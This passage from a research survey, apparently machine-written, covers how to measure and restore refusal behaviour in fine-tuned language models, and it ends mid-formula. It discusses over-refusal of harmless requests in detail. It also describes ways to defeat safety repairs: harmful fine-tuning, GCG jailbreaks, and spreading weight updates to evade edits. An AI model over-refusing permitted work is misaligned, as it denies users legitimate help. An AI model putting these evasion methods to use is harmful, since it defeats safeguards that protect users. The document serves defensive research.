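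Phrase matching can also miss successful recovery. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, the classifier rated 99.6% of AdvBench answers as not harmful, but phrase matching found refusals in only 7.1%. They attribute the gap to polite refusals that aren't on the phrase list. Much of it may arise because the list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", which Llama 3.1 models often use. A curly apostrophe can also prevent a match, and Lee and colleagues had to standardise apostrophes in some of their tests.

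Answers that apologise and then comply cause the opposite error. Chawla and colleagues found them in the mathematics model and in some undefended models asked about fraud and privacy. Their 150-token limit can also make refusals look rarer by cutting off an answer during a long preamble, before the refusal.

### Why "refused" and "not harmful" need separate numbers

A refusal rate measures whether the model recovered its old behaviour, and a harmful response rate measures whether users can get harmful content. Neither can replace the other, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for example by correcting a dangerous assumption. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that refusal rates alone did not explain which of four large Chinese models gave the fewest unsafe answers.

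A model can also have a low harmful response rate because it is broken. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusal in African languages, sensibly doesn't treat incoherent or incomplete text as evidence of safety. Its rubric also counts an answer as harmful if it gives harmful help alongside a disclaimer or partial refusal.

A perplexity check can miss incoherent answers from methods that change a model's activations. An answer that keeps repeating "I cannot" matches a refusal phrase and has very low perplexity, so it passes both of Lee and colleagues' tests. They found 1,273 such answers among 28,417 apparent refusals, and 90% came from a control experiment that steered the model's activations. Checking for repeated three-word sequences catches these loops.

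Harmful answers also differ in how much harm they could do. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. One wrote a vague remark about the economy and the other a list of abuse. The scorer marked both as having complied, but a toxicity classifier gave the remark 0.04 out of 1 and the list 0.90.

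### Safety and usefulness in the same configuration

A safety score from one configuration and a usefulness score from another don't describe any single system that a deployer could run. Chawla and colleagues measured AlignBeam's safety with three beams, a judge and a safety prompt for the anchor. They measured task accuracy with one beam, no judge and a more permissive anchor prompt. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both mathematics and medical questions, but it might have fallen further in the safer configuration.

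The medical result would be weak evidence in any configuration, because a defence can hardly lower a score that is already below chance. The undefended model scored 13.1% on what the paper describes as multiple-choice questions, where guessing among five options would score 20%.

Their classifier results on harmless requests don't help either. They define accuracy there as the share of answers judged safe, and report 3.0% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JailbreakBench's harmless requests. That model can't be giving unsafe answers to 97% of them, so the column probably shows the share flagged as unsafe. If so, it measures neither refusal nor usefulness.

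### Fine-tuning makes the measurements less stable

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination, and saved every model after each of five epochs. With some extra runs, this gave 150 versions. They tested each version on Sorry-Bench, which has 440 requests split evenly across 44 categories, and measured the share of requests it fulfilled.

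Repeated tests of the same model gave different scores because the software draws tokens at random. The scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to insult Asian students, one model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another. Changing the training seed added more variation. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama versions that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of requests. A researcher comparing one model trained with a defence to one trained without it could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the defence.

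Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes the software pick less likely tokens more often, increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. Its results are therefore better evidence of how unstable the measurements are than of how much refusal an aligned model loses.

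Scores for hosted models are also harder to interpret because the provider may have added its own safeguards. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the same data lowered its harmfulness score, which Fraser and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI had done so. Partway through testing, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, so they dropped ten questions from the remaining tests.

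Refusal rates are less reliable when measured on small test sets. When Chawla and colleagues ran AlignBeam with three seeds, the refusal rate ranged from 94.4% to 95.2% on AdvBench's 520 requests and from 64.5% to 79.0% on HarmBench's 62 contextual requests.

A defence can appear to work only because its test presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise, a method meant to make safety training survive harmful fine-tuning. The original code never shuffled the examples. When they shuffled them but kept the same model, code and settings, some attacks succeeded. Small changes to the prompt template or the training software also changed the results of the defences they tested.

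### A shared benchmark for fine-tuning defences

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) ran its own comparison because different papers use different models, data and scorers. In *TamperBench*, the most systematic attempt at a common test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open models through nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmless text. For almost every pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and training length, and kept the most harmful result.

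A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under its worst attack.

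Two of their findings apply to any test of recovery. Small models can look safer because they are less capable. After harmful attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, where higher means more harmful. Their refusal rates were almost the same (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's harmful answers were lower in quality. The choice of scorer again affected the results. Scored by GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model averaged 0.85 with or without a defence called CRL. A smaller model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT rubric gave 0.70 with the defence and 0.76 without it.

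TamperBench covers defences that developers build into a model before releasing it, so it doesn't rank any of the inference-time methods. Its attackers have the model's weights, whereas a benchmark for inference-time recovery would need an attacker who controls the training data or the prompts while someone else runs the model. Such a benchmark could still use TamperBench's search over settings and its limit on lost ability.

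### A test protocol

The following protocol would avoid most of these problems:

1. **Start with a model that refuses.** Lee and colleagues excluded a Mistral model because it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests before any attack. They also excluded runs in which fine-tuning left refusal above 20%, since there was too little damage to repair. Studies of milder damage need a lower bar, but should still report how much refusal was lost.
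2. **Vary the kind and amount of fine-tuning data.** The data should include general instructions, a narrow task, openly harmful examples and a mixture of harmless and harmful ones. Lee and colleagues used 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and recommend reporting the amount at which a defence fails as well as the range in which it works.
3. **Repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds.** Three is a bare minimum, and five gives a better idea of the spread. The test requests should stay the same, and the report should give the range as well as the average.
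4. **Include the right baselines.** These are the untouched aligned model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the defence. A dummy defence is also useful, such as a random vector of the same length or an anchor without safety training, because it shows how much of the effect comes from the safety signal.
5. **Score complete answers twice.** One scorer should detect refusal and another harm, with a separate check for nonsense. Someone should read a sample of the answers on which they disagree.
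6. **Test safety, over-refusal and task accuracy with identical settings.** The harmful requests should include disguised ones, and the harmless ones should include both ordinary and alarming-sounding requests. One repair that Lee and colleagues tested reached 98% refusal on harmful requests but also refused 66% of harmless ones.
7. **Decide in advance what counts as success.** *SafeStart* (2026), which studies safety loss in models that run with some of their components switched off, compares answers to the same requests and sets a margin of 3 percentage points for calling a repaired model no worse than the original. Sample size limits such claims. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, its true rate could still be about 3%.
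8. **Let an attacker adapt to the defence.** The attacker should know how it works and be free to design the fine-tuning data, the prompts or both, within the access that a real customer would have. Lee and colleagues tested two defences that protect or repair the weights, and attackers who knew about them brought refusal down to 0% in both cases.

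## What does recovery cost in usefulness, speed and access?

A recovery method can worsen or block answers to harmless requests, and it uses computing time and memory. Many methods also use parts of the model that a deployer may not have access to. Few papers measure all of these drawbacks.

The table's mathematics scores for safety prompts and SafeDecoding come from *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which compared several defences on ordinary chat models. The OR-Bench-Hard figures are Chawla and colleagues' results on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The figures for Any-Depth Alignment's refusals come from an unmodified Gemma-2-9B. Memory figures in gigabytes are estimates based on two bytes per weight.

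| Method | Task accuracy | Harmless requests | Added computation | Added memory | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety prompt | Maths 81.5% → 69.1% (Llama 3.1) | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard 11.0% → 14.7% | A longer prompt | Very little | Prompt |
| Forced opening | Not measured | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard 11.0% → 23.7% | 2.4 to 3.2 times the original time | Very little | First words of the answer |
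| SafeDecoding | Maths 81.5% → 68.7% (Llama 3.1) | Varies by model | A second model for two tokens | A LoRA adapter | Token probabilities; weights to train the expert |
| AlignBeam | Maths 77.0% → 76.6% (one candidate answer) | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard 11.0% → 22.3% (three candidates) | About 2 times the original time with one candidate, 4.6 to 6.6 with three | Not measured; about 6 GB for the anchor | Token probabilities |
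| SafetyLock | Arithmetic 86.3% → 85.6% | Answers to ordinary instructions 99.4% → 98.1%; alarming-sounding requests not measured | Very little | None | Activations; aligned base model once |
| HyperSafe | Average of 12 tasks 69.3% → 68.5% (Llama 3) | Not measured | A side network on every prompt; time not measured | About 0.5 to 0.6 GB per model | Activations |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Flags at most 1.8% of task questions | Flags 0.4% of XSTest | About 25 ms per check | 2 to 3 MB | Activations |
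| Any-Depth Alignment, lookahead | Flags at most 0.6% of task questions | Flags 6.2% of XSTest | Up to 20 tokens per check | Not measured | Template tokens inside the answer |
| Separate guard model | Flags up to 13.2% of task questions | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard 11.0% → 34.5% | Its own pass over the text | About 24 GB for 12 billion parameters | Text |

### Worse answers and missing answers

How much a safety prompt reduces task performance depends on the model. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a reminder to behave responsibly lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on school mathematics by 12.4 points and roughly halved Vicuna-7B's, from 21.5% to 11.4%. Qwen3-8B lost only 0.4 points. A deployer therefore can't assume that a prompt will preserve performance just because it is simple to add.

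SafeDecoding lowered all three models' scores on the same mathematics test by 10.9 to 12.8 points. It had barely lowered scores on MT-Bench, so a test of general helpfulness can miss damage to a particular skill. Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to SafeDecoding correcting the model's probabilities even when there is no sign of risk. In their alternative, a small safety-trained model intervenes only once its accumulated disagreement with the main model passes a threshold. With this method, Vicuna lost 3.7 points, Llama lost 2.7 and Qwen3 lost none.

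HyperSafe loses accuracy only by blocking requests, and the blocked requests can be concentrated in a few tasks. On Llama 3, Aliev and colleagues report an average loss of 0.8 points, but nearly four fifths of the total loss came from two of the twelve tasks. Accuracy on AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The detector may flag news about wars and crimes as harmful, though the Qwen2 version lost nothing on the same task. For a newsroom using the Llama version to sort articles, the average would greatly understate the loss.

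Chawla and colleagues measured AlignBeam's 0.4-point loss in its lower-compute configuration, where they also compared free-form medical answers with reference answers. The answers' similarity in meaning to the references fell from 0.596 to 0.581, on a scale where 1 is identical, so light mixing seems to change ordinary answers little.

### Refusing harmless requests

AlignBeam's drawback is much clearer in how often the model refuses requests. With the Llama base model, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10% to 26% on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests. Refusals on XSTest rose more, from 5.6% to 40.0%, but these include correct refusals of harmful requests. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 8.2% to 30.2%.

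Mixing in the anchor for more tokens helps with models that abandon their refusals, but it also increases refusals of harmless requests. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 22.8% with six mixed tokens to 32.4% with 20. Lowering the anchor's weight helped little on this set, where refusals stayed between 17.8% and 20.2% across the weights that Chawla and colleagues tried. They conclude that the anchor's own tendency to refuse limits how far the rate can fall.

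The only aligned chat model that AlignBeam's authors fine-tuned, using wealth-management data, refused 53% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests with the defence on. The paper doesn't give the model's refusal rate without the defence. It also reports two refusal rates for the original chat model with AlignBeam on the same 100 requests, 8% in one table and 37% in another. AlignBeam could therefore increase refusals of harmless requests by fine-tuned chat models much more or much less than the base-model results suggest.

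Shen and colleagues' results on FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, don't support their claim that their gated method reduces unsafe answers without increasing false refusals. With the method, the share of these requests that got a useful answer fell from 79.2% to 65.0% on Vicuna, from 22.0% to 16.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 60.0% to 45.1% on Qwen3. SafeDecoding lowered the share to 49.9% on Vicuna but raised it to 29.7% on Llama.

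Separate guard models also flag harmless requests, including some without alarming words. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of XSTest requests, but 13.2% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU and 6.7% of a set of programming problems. Their own probe flagged 0.3% of the MMLU questions and none of the programming problems. An operator should test a filter on ordinary requests from its own service as well as on a standard over-refusal set.

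In Chhabra and colleagues' experiments, SafetyLock caused far fewer false refusals than plain activation addition. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test SafetyLock on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where we would expect most of its mistakes.

### Refusals that repeat or never end

Even a correct refusal can be unpleasant to read. Shen and colleagues found that both added safety text and changes to the logits can make a model repeat itself or fail to finish a refusal properly. In one example, a model using speculative safety-aware decoding, an earlier method that relies on a small safety-trained guide, began to comply with a jailbreak, stopped mid-sentence, and then repeated "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request" more than 20 times.

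A model normally ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token. Shen and colleagues argue that these defences put so much probability on a few refusal words that the model rarely produces that token. Each repetition of the refusal words then makes another more likely. They don't report how often this repetition occurs.

To fix this, they look for a refusal phrase in the recent text, allow at most 128 more tokens and try to stop at the end of a sentence. They report that this doesn't change the refusal rate. The published rule also triggers on emoji and on the phrase "I cannot", both of which can appear in helpful answers, so an operator should apply it only after the system has decided to refuse. Sending a prewritten refusal avoids the problem and saves the computation a loop would waste.

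### How much slower is the answer?

With three candidate answers and a judge, AlignBeam raised the average time per request on the Llama base model from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. The user also can't read the answer as the model writes it, because the judge has to see all three candidates first. Finishing the candidates takes about 69% of the time and mixing about 30%, so reducing the number of candidates saves far more time than mixing fewer tokens. With one candidate, AlignBeam takes about twice as long as the undefended model and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

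These timings are rough. Chawla and colleagues report that a forced opening alone makes the model 2.4 to 3.2 times slower, but it adds only about ten tokens of fixed text, so most of the slowdown must come from something else, such as longer answers or inefficient software. They list the mathematics model's slowdown as 6.61 times, but their times of 5.6 and 25.8 seconds give 4.6. They also timed the guard-model filters in a three-candidate set-up, which probably explains why a filter that only reads the prompt appears to be 4.1 to 6.0 times slower.

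HyperSafe's side network scores every prompt, including the vast majority that are harmless. The network is 3% to 4% of the main model's size, so it should add about 3% to 4% more computation while the model processes the prompt and none while the model generates its response. Aliev and colleagues didn't time the network. A separate 12-billion-parameter guard would need about one and a half times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter model to process the same prompt.

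Whether the guard or HyperSafe uses less memory depends on how many fine-tuned models the operator has loaded at the same time. One guard of about 24 GB can serve all of them, while HyperSafe needs a side network of 0.5 to 0.6 GB for each. The guard would therefore use less memory with more than about 40 to 50 models loaded.

### When caching and speculative decoding help

A language model caches the results of its attention calculations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again for each new token. An operator can compute the cache for a fixed safety prompt once and reuse it for every request. A long prompt then adds much less computation, although the model must still attend to it when processing each new token.

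Any-Depth Alignment benefits more because its probe can use the main model's cache. Zhang and colleagues found that each check took about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the text's length. A guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB of extra memory to process a 10,000-token answer from scratch. The guard can't use the main model's cache because its weights are different, but it could keep its own and process only the new text.

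For a 500-token answer with a check every 25 tokens, the probe would run 20 times and add about half a second. If writing a token takes 25 milliseconds, about as long as a check, the answer takes 12.5 seconds and the checks add 4%. The lookahead version could add up to 400 tokens, or 80%. Checking every 100 tokens would reduce that maximum to 20%.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. It saves time if the large model accepts most of them. A recovery method that already runs a small guide could use it for this purpose as well. Suppose the guide takes 15% as long per token as the large model and proposes four tokens at a time. One round then takes 1 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.6 units of time, where one unit is a pass of the large model. If each proposal has an independent chance a of being accepted, the average number of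 tokens per round is

(1 − a⁵) / (1 − a).

At a = 0.8, this gives 3.36 tokens, and the system runs 2.1 times as fast as the large model alone. At a = 0.3, it gives 1.43 tokens, and the system runs about 11% slower. The two models should agree more on harmless requests, which make up most traffic. But fine-tuning the large model on specialist data could make it harder for a general guide to predict, which would reduce the speedup.

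There is little evidence of a net time saving in practice. Shen and colleagues measured 17.0 tokens per second for speculative safety-aware decoding and 17.8 for their own method, but they didn't time the undefended model. Their method's gate avoids most of the mixing, but the small guide model still runs at every token.

### What the deployer must be able to reach

Customers of a hosted service can't read activations, but some may be able to use the lookahead version of Any-Depth Alignment, which only requires inserting template tokens partway through an answer. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations they couldn't read. The method restored the refusal rate to above 95% even with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place.

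Mixing methods need token probabilities and control over which token comes next. A hosted service could require a separate request for each mixed token, and the network delay might then exceed the computing time.

Some methods also require access to other models during setup. Zhu and colleagues take 2 to 10 minutes to compute SafetyLock's directions from the original aligned model, and can then add them to a fine-tuned version in less than 0.01 seconds. Training HyperSafe's hypernetwork requires many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so it suits a company hosting hundreds of models much better than a developer with one.

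### What a small rise in over-refusal means at scale

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A defence cuts the harmful response rate from 25% to 1% but refuses an extra 2% of harmless requests. Of the 1,000 harmful requests, 10 now get a harmful answer instead of 250, so the defence prevents 240. It also refuses an extra 20,000 or so of the 999,000 harmless requests, about 83 for each harmful answer prevented.

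If h is the harmful share of traffic, r the rise in over-refusal and d the fall in the harmful response rate, the number of harmless refusals per harmful answer prevented is

(1 − h) × r / (h × d).

With r = 0.02 and d = 0.24, the result depends heavily on h:

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful answers prevented per day | Extra harmless refusals per day | Refusals per harmful answer prevented |
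| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 24 | 19,998 | 833 |
| 0.1% | 240 | 19,980 | 83 |
| 1% | 2,400 | 19,800 | 8 |
| 10% | 24,000 | 18,000 | 0.75 |

The two numbers are equal when about 7.7% of requests are harmful. The defence may still be worthwhile below that point if the harm it prevents is serious enough. Refusing 83 recipes may be justified to withhold one set of instructions for a weapon, but not to prevent one rude joke.

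The value of r should come from the service's own traffic. Refusal rates on a deliberately difficult set such as OR-Bench-Hard would greatly exaggerate it. SafetyLock's loss of 1.3 points on ordinary instructions is a closer comparison, although a medical or security service would receive more requests that sound dangerous.

An operator can refuse fewer harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented by using a computationally heavy defence only on requests flagged by a lighter detector. Suppose the detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In the original example, it would send 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless requests to the defence. The flagged harmless requests probably look suspicious, so suppose the defence refuses an extra 20% of them instead of 2%. It would then prevent 216 harmful answers and refuse about 2,000 harmless requests, or 9 for each harmful answer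 prevented. Even if the defence took five times as much computation as an ordinary answer, using it on 1.1% of requests would raise total computation by about 4%, plus whatever the detector uses.

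## Does repairing the weights or guarding the training run work better?

Inference-time recovery compensates for the damage to refusal without changing the model's weights. A developer who has the weights can instead repair them after fine-tuning, and whoever runs the training can try to prevent the damage. A good repair adds no computing time when the model answers, and it remains in any downloaded copy. But editing the weights can worsen the model's performance on the task it was fine-tuned for.

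### Projecting or pruning the update

Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, and the earlier repairs edit the update ΔW. Safe LoRA (2024) subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned model's to find what safety training changed. It then projects ΔW onto the directions of that change in the layers where ΔW differs most from it. Antidote (2024) uses calibration prompts to find the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers and removes them. Panacea (2025) adds an optimised perturbation to the fine-tuned weights.

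Safe LoRA and Antidote give only a partial repair in later comparisons. Bach and Tran (2026) report in *Guardrails in Logit Space* that Safe LoRA lowered the harmful response rate of a Llama-2 model trained on Alpaca from 23.7% to 15.7%. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 to write database queries. Antidote lowered the model's harmful response rate from 15.4% to 10.8%, but also lowered its task score from 99.4 to 92.5.

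A stronger projection can restore much more refusal, but it discards most of the fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues applied a projection like Safe LoRA's to Llama-3.1-8B after training it on 100 harmful examples. At full strength, the projection restored refusal to 80–96% but left only 8–17% of the update's size. When they shrank the update by the same amount without changing its direction, refusal returned to 28–78%. Changing the direction therefore helps, but much of the recovery comes from undoing the training. With a weaker projection, refusal stayed at 4% or less. These models had learned only harmful answers, so the test doesn't show how much of a useful task would survive.

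### A corrective step on one safe example

Zhang and colleagues' OneShot method trains the damaged model on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. Training lasts ten epochs and takes one or two minutes of computing time for a 7-billion-parameter model.

To choose the example, the researchers collected 256 harmful requests with refusals and searched for the one that minimises

D(original, repaired) on harmful prompts + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on task prompts,

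where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions. The repaired model should thus behave like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model on its task. The search picked a general question about getting past security checks, with a two-sentence refusal. Narrower examples did less well. On a damaged Llama-2 model, a refusal about malware left a harmful response rate of 16.4%, compared with 0.3% or less for three general ones.

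These are the harmful response rates for models trained on 100 harmful examples:

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After OneShot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on database queries, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, with and without 100 harmful examples mixed in. OneShot lowered the task scores by at most 0.3 points.

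Their explanation is that training on any refusal changes the weights in nearly the same way. For the single example, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training would move the weights. In each weight matrix, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. Those directions also overlapped heavily with the ones from all 256 examples (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap).

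They also prove that the number of training steps needed to learn this one refusal doesn't grow with the size of the model, assuming that the training loss curves in only a few directions. The proof doesn't show that the model will then refuse other harmful requests or still answer harmless ones.

### Why did OneShot damage some tasks in another test?

Aliev and colleagues tested OneShot on the same 24 fine-tuned models as their own detector, HyperSafe. OneShot again cut harmful answers sharply, but some of the models became nearly useless at their tasks.

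| Model and measure | Fine-tuned | OneShot | HyperSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 22.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, average task accuracy | 69.3% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC (science questions) | 86.6% | 18.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes (instructions) | 54.9% | 16.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 30.8% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
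| Qwen2-7B, average task accuracy | 73.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, ARC | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 93.2% | 58.0% | 92.8% |

On Llama-3, ARC, OpenHermes, Alpaca, Dolly and NQ-Open (a set of factual questions) account for about 94% of the accuracy lost across the twelve tasks. Accuracy on most of the other tasks hardly changed. OneShot even raised the rate of harmful answers in a few models. For the Llama-3 model that sorts news articles, the rate on HEx-PHI rose from 5.3% to 9.3%.

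Aliev and colleagues do not report their OneShot settings or explain the losses. Over-refusal is a likely cause. ARC questions usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 18.8% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues raised the strength of a related correction on Llama-2 above 1.2 times the normal level, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. A fixed number of training steps could be right for one fine-tuned model and too many for another.

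The choice of tasks may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues used three narrow tasks, while three of the five tasks that the repair harmed most on Llama-3 are general instruction sets, whose requests look more like the safe example. But this doesn't explain the harm on ARC, or why the ARC model based on Qwen2 was unharmed. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern either, since ARC has about 2,400 training examples and Alpaca has 52,000. Counting the refusals among the wrong ARC answers would directly test the over-refusal explanation, as would repeating the repair with a smaller step.

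HyperSafe clearly did better in this comparison, but the test favored it. It had 50 prompts from each task to adjust to, and the comparison included no harmless requests from outside the task, which it may block too often. OneShot takes so little time that a developer can try several strengths and keep one that passes the task tests, if any does.

### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

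In November 2026, Chhabra and colleagues presented SPECTRA, which builds the aligned model's refusal direction r into one layer of the fine-tuned model. It needs no training. The software runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and finds the directions in which a weight matrix W produces its largest outputs. A projection Π keeps only the part of an output that lies in those directions. The edited matrix is

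W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

If the layer used to turn an input x into h = Wx, it now produces

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r.

The push along r is therefore proportional to the refusal signal already in h, r · Πh. With α = 0.07, a signal of 10 produces a push of 0.7r, and a signal of 1 produces 0.07r. This is why the edit can leave outputs for harmless requests almost unchanged. It also means the edit can only amplify what is already there. If fine-tuning has erased the signal, the edit has no effect, and if the signal has become negative, the edit pushes the model further from refusing.

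The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit, including those of the GCG jailbreak.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain AdvBench requests | Harmful requests from its own field | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
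| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

Only the Gemma finance model had lost much refusal of plain requests, so it is the main test of recovery, and the edit worked very well on it. The edit also had its largest side effects on this model. Accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%, and false refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions rose by 1.3 points. Across the five models, false refusals rose by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 15.0 for SafeMERGE, which merges some layers with those of a safer model. Chhabra and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound alarming.

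The projection kept at least half of the available dimensions in every model, and about three quarters in the legal one, so the edit may be less selective than readers would expect from its description as low-rank. A developer also has to choose the edit's strength and the number of dimensions separately for each model, which requires test prompts.

### Removing the largest part of the update

A weight update can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest. If the effect of harmful training is mostly in the first few pieces, deleting them might repair the model. Lee and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by removing the first two.

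In four models whose attention layers alone were briefly fine-tuned, the repair brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%, while deleting two random pieces never brought it above 26%. The repaired models refused fewer than 1% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests. But ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair on Llama-3.1-8B. When the fine-tune also covered the feed-forward layers, the repaired model recovered 74% of its original refusal rate instead of 99%. After eight epochs of such training, it recovered only 35%.

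An attacker who knows about this repair can defeat it by spreading the update evenly over many pieces. When the update was spread this way, the two largest pieces held 15% of its squared size instead of about 60%. With those two removed, the model still refused nothing, and Llama Guard rated 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe. A warning system based on the shape of the update flagged all three models attacked this way but missed the other 11 cases in which the repair failed, ten of which were ordinary fine-tunes.

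The repair can also remove the improvement the customer wanted from fine-tuning. In nine fine-tunes that mixed harmless instructions with some harmful examples, Lee and colleagues deleted just enough pieces to restore refusal. The repaired models gave the reference answers nearly as much probability as before, but the answers they wrote themselves kept only 28% of the improvement from fine-tuning, measured by overlap with the reference answers.

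### Guarding the training run

Whoever runs the training can limit how far the model drifts while it learns. Bach and Tran's safety token regularisation, from April 2026, picks a few words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalises changes to their logits. The training loss becomes

task loss + λ × average over positions of Σₖ (original logitₖ − new logitₖ)²,

where the sum runs over the chosen tokens and λ sets the strength. Each training step took 34% longer than with LoRA alone.

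Bach and Tran compared this with defences at the other three stages, after training on Alpaca. The table gives harmful response rates.

| Defence | When it acts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 20.2% | 41.1% |
| Safety token regularisation ("I") | During | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Safe LoRA | After, in the weights | 15.7% | 8.5% |
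| InferAligner | At inference | 13.5% | 7.7% |

Here the training-time defence did best, clearly beating InferAligner, which steers activations when a request looks harmful. The table reports only harm, so it doesn't show whether any method caused over-refusal. For their own method, Bach and Tran also report how well the model learned Alpaca, with loss on unseen examples rising only from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81.

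The method's benefit may have little to do with refusal words. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, so part of the benefit probably comes from keeping the model close to its original state. The penalty also has a gap, because it fixes the logit of "cannot" but lets the logits of compliant words rise, and softmax depends on the difference between logits. If "I" starts at 5 and "Sure" at 3, "I" is about seven times as likely. If training raises "Sure" to 8, "Sure" becomes about 20 times as likely as "I", and the penalty stays at zero. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples, its harmful response rate was 0% with the method and 62.3% without it. Nobody has tested the method on data designed to exploit the gap.

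Protecting the first words of a response would probably not be enough for a model that starts a refusal and then abandons it, as Tian and colleagues' coding model does.

Layer freezing is a blunter way to limit drift. Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the depth at which copied activations had restored refusal and trained only the layers above. With 100 harmful examples this failed on all six models. With a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, it worked on Llama-3.1-8B:

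| Harmful share of 100 examples | Refusal, all layers trained | Refusal, lower layers frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The model still learned its task with the layers frozen. Freezing the same number of upper layers instead left refusal at 2% to 6% in the first row, so it matters which layers are frozen. A hosting company could use this defense to protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but an attacker can defeat it by adding more. Leaving less of the model trainable doesn't reliably help either, because training a single layer cut refusal to 13% or less in four of the six models.

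### Preparing the model before anyone fine-tunes it

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two defences that a company can build into the base model, Vaccine and Booster, in September. Vaccine shifts the model's activations in the direction that most weakens its safe answers, and trains it to answer safely despite the shift. Booster simulates a small harmful weight update and measures how much it changes the gradient. The combined training step follows

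g = gₛ + λ(gₕ − g̃ₕ),

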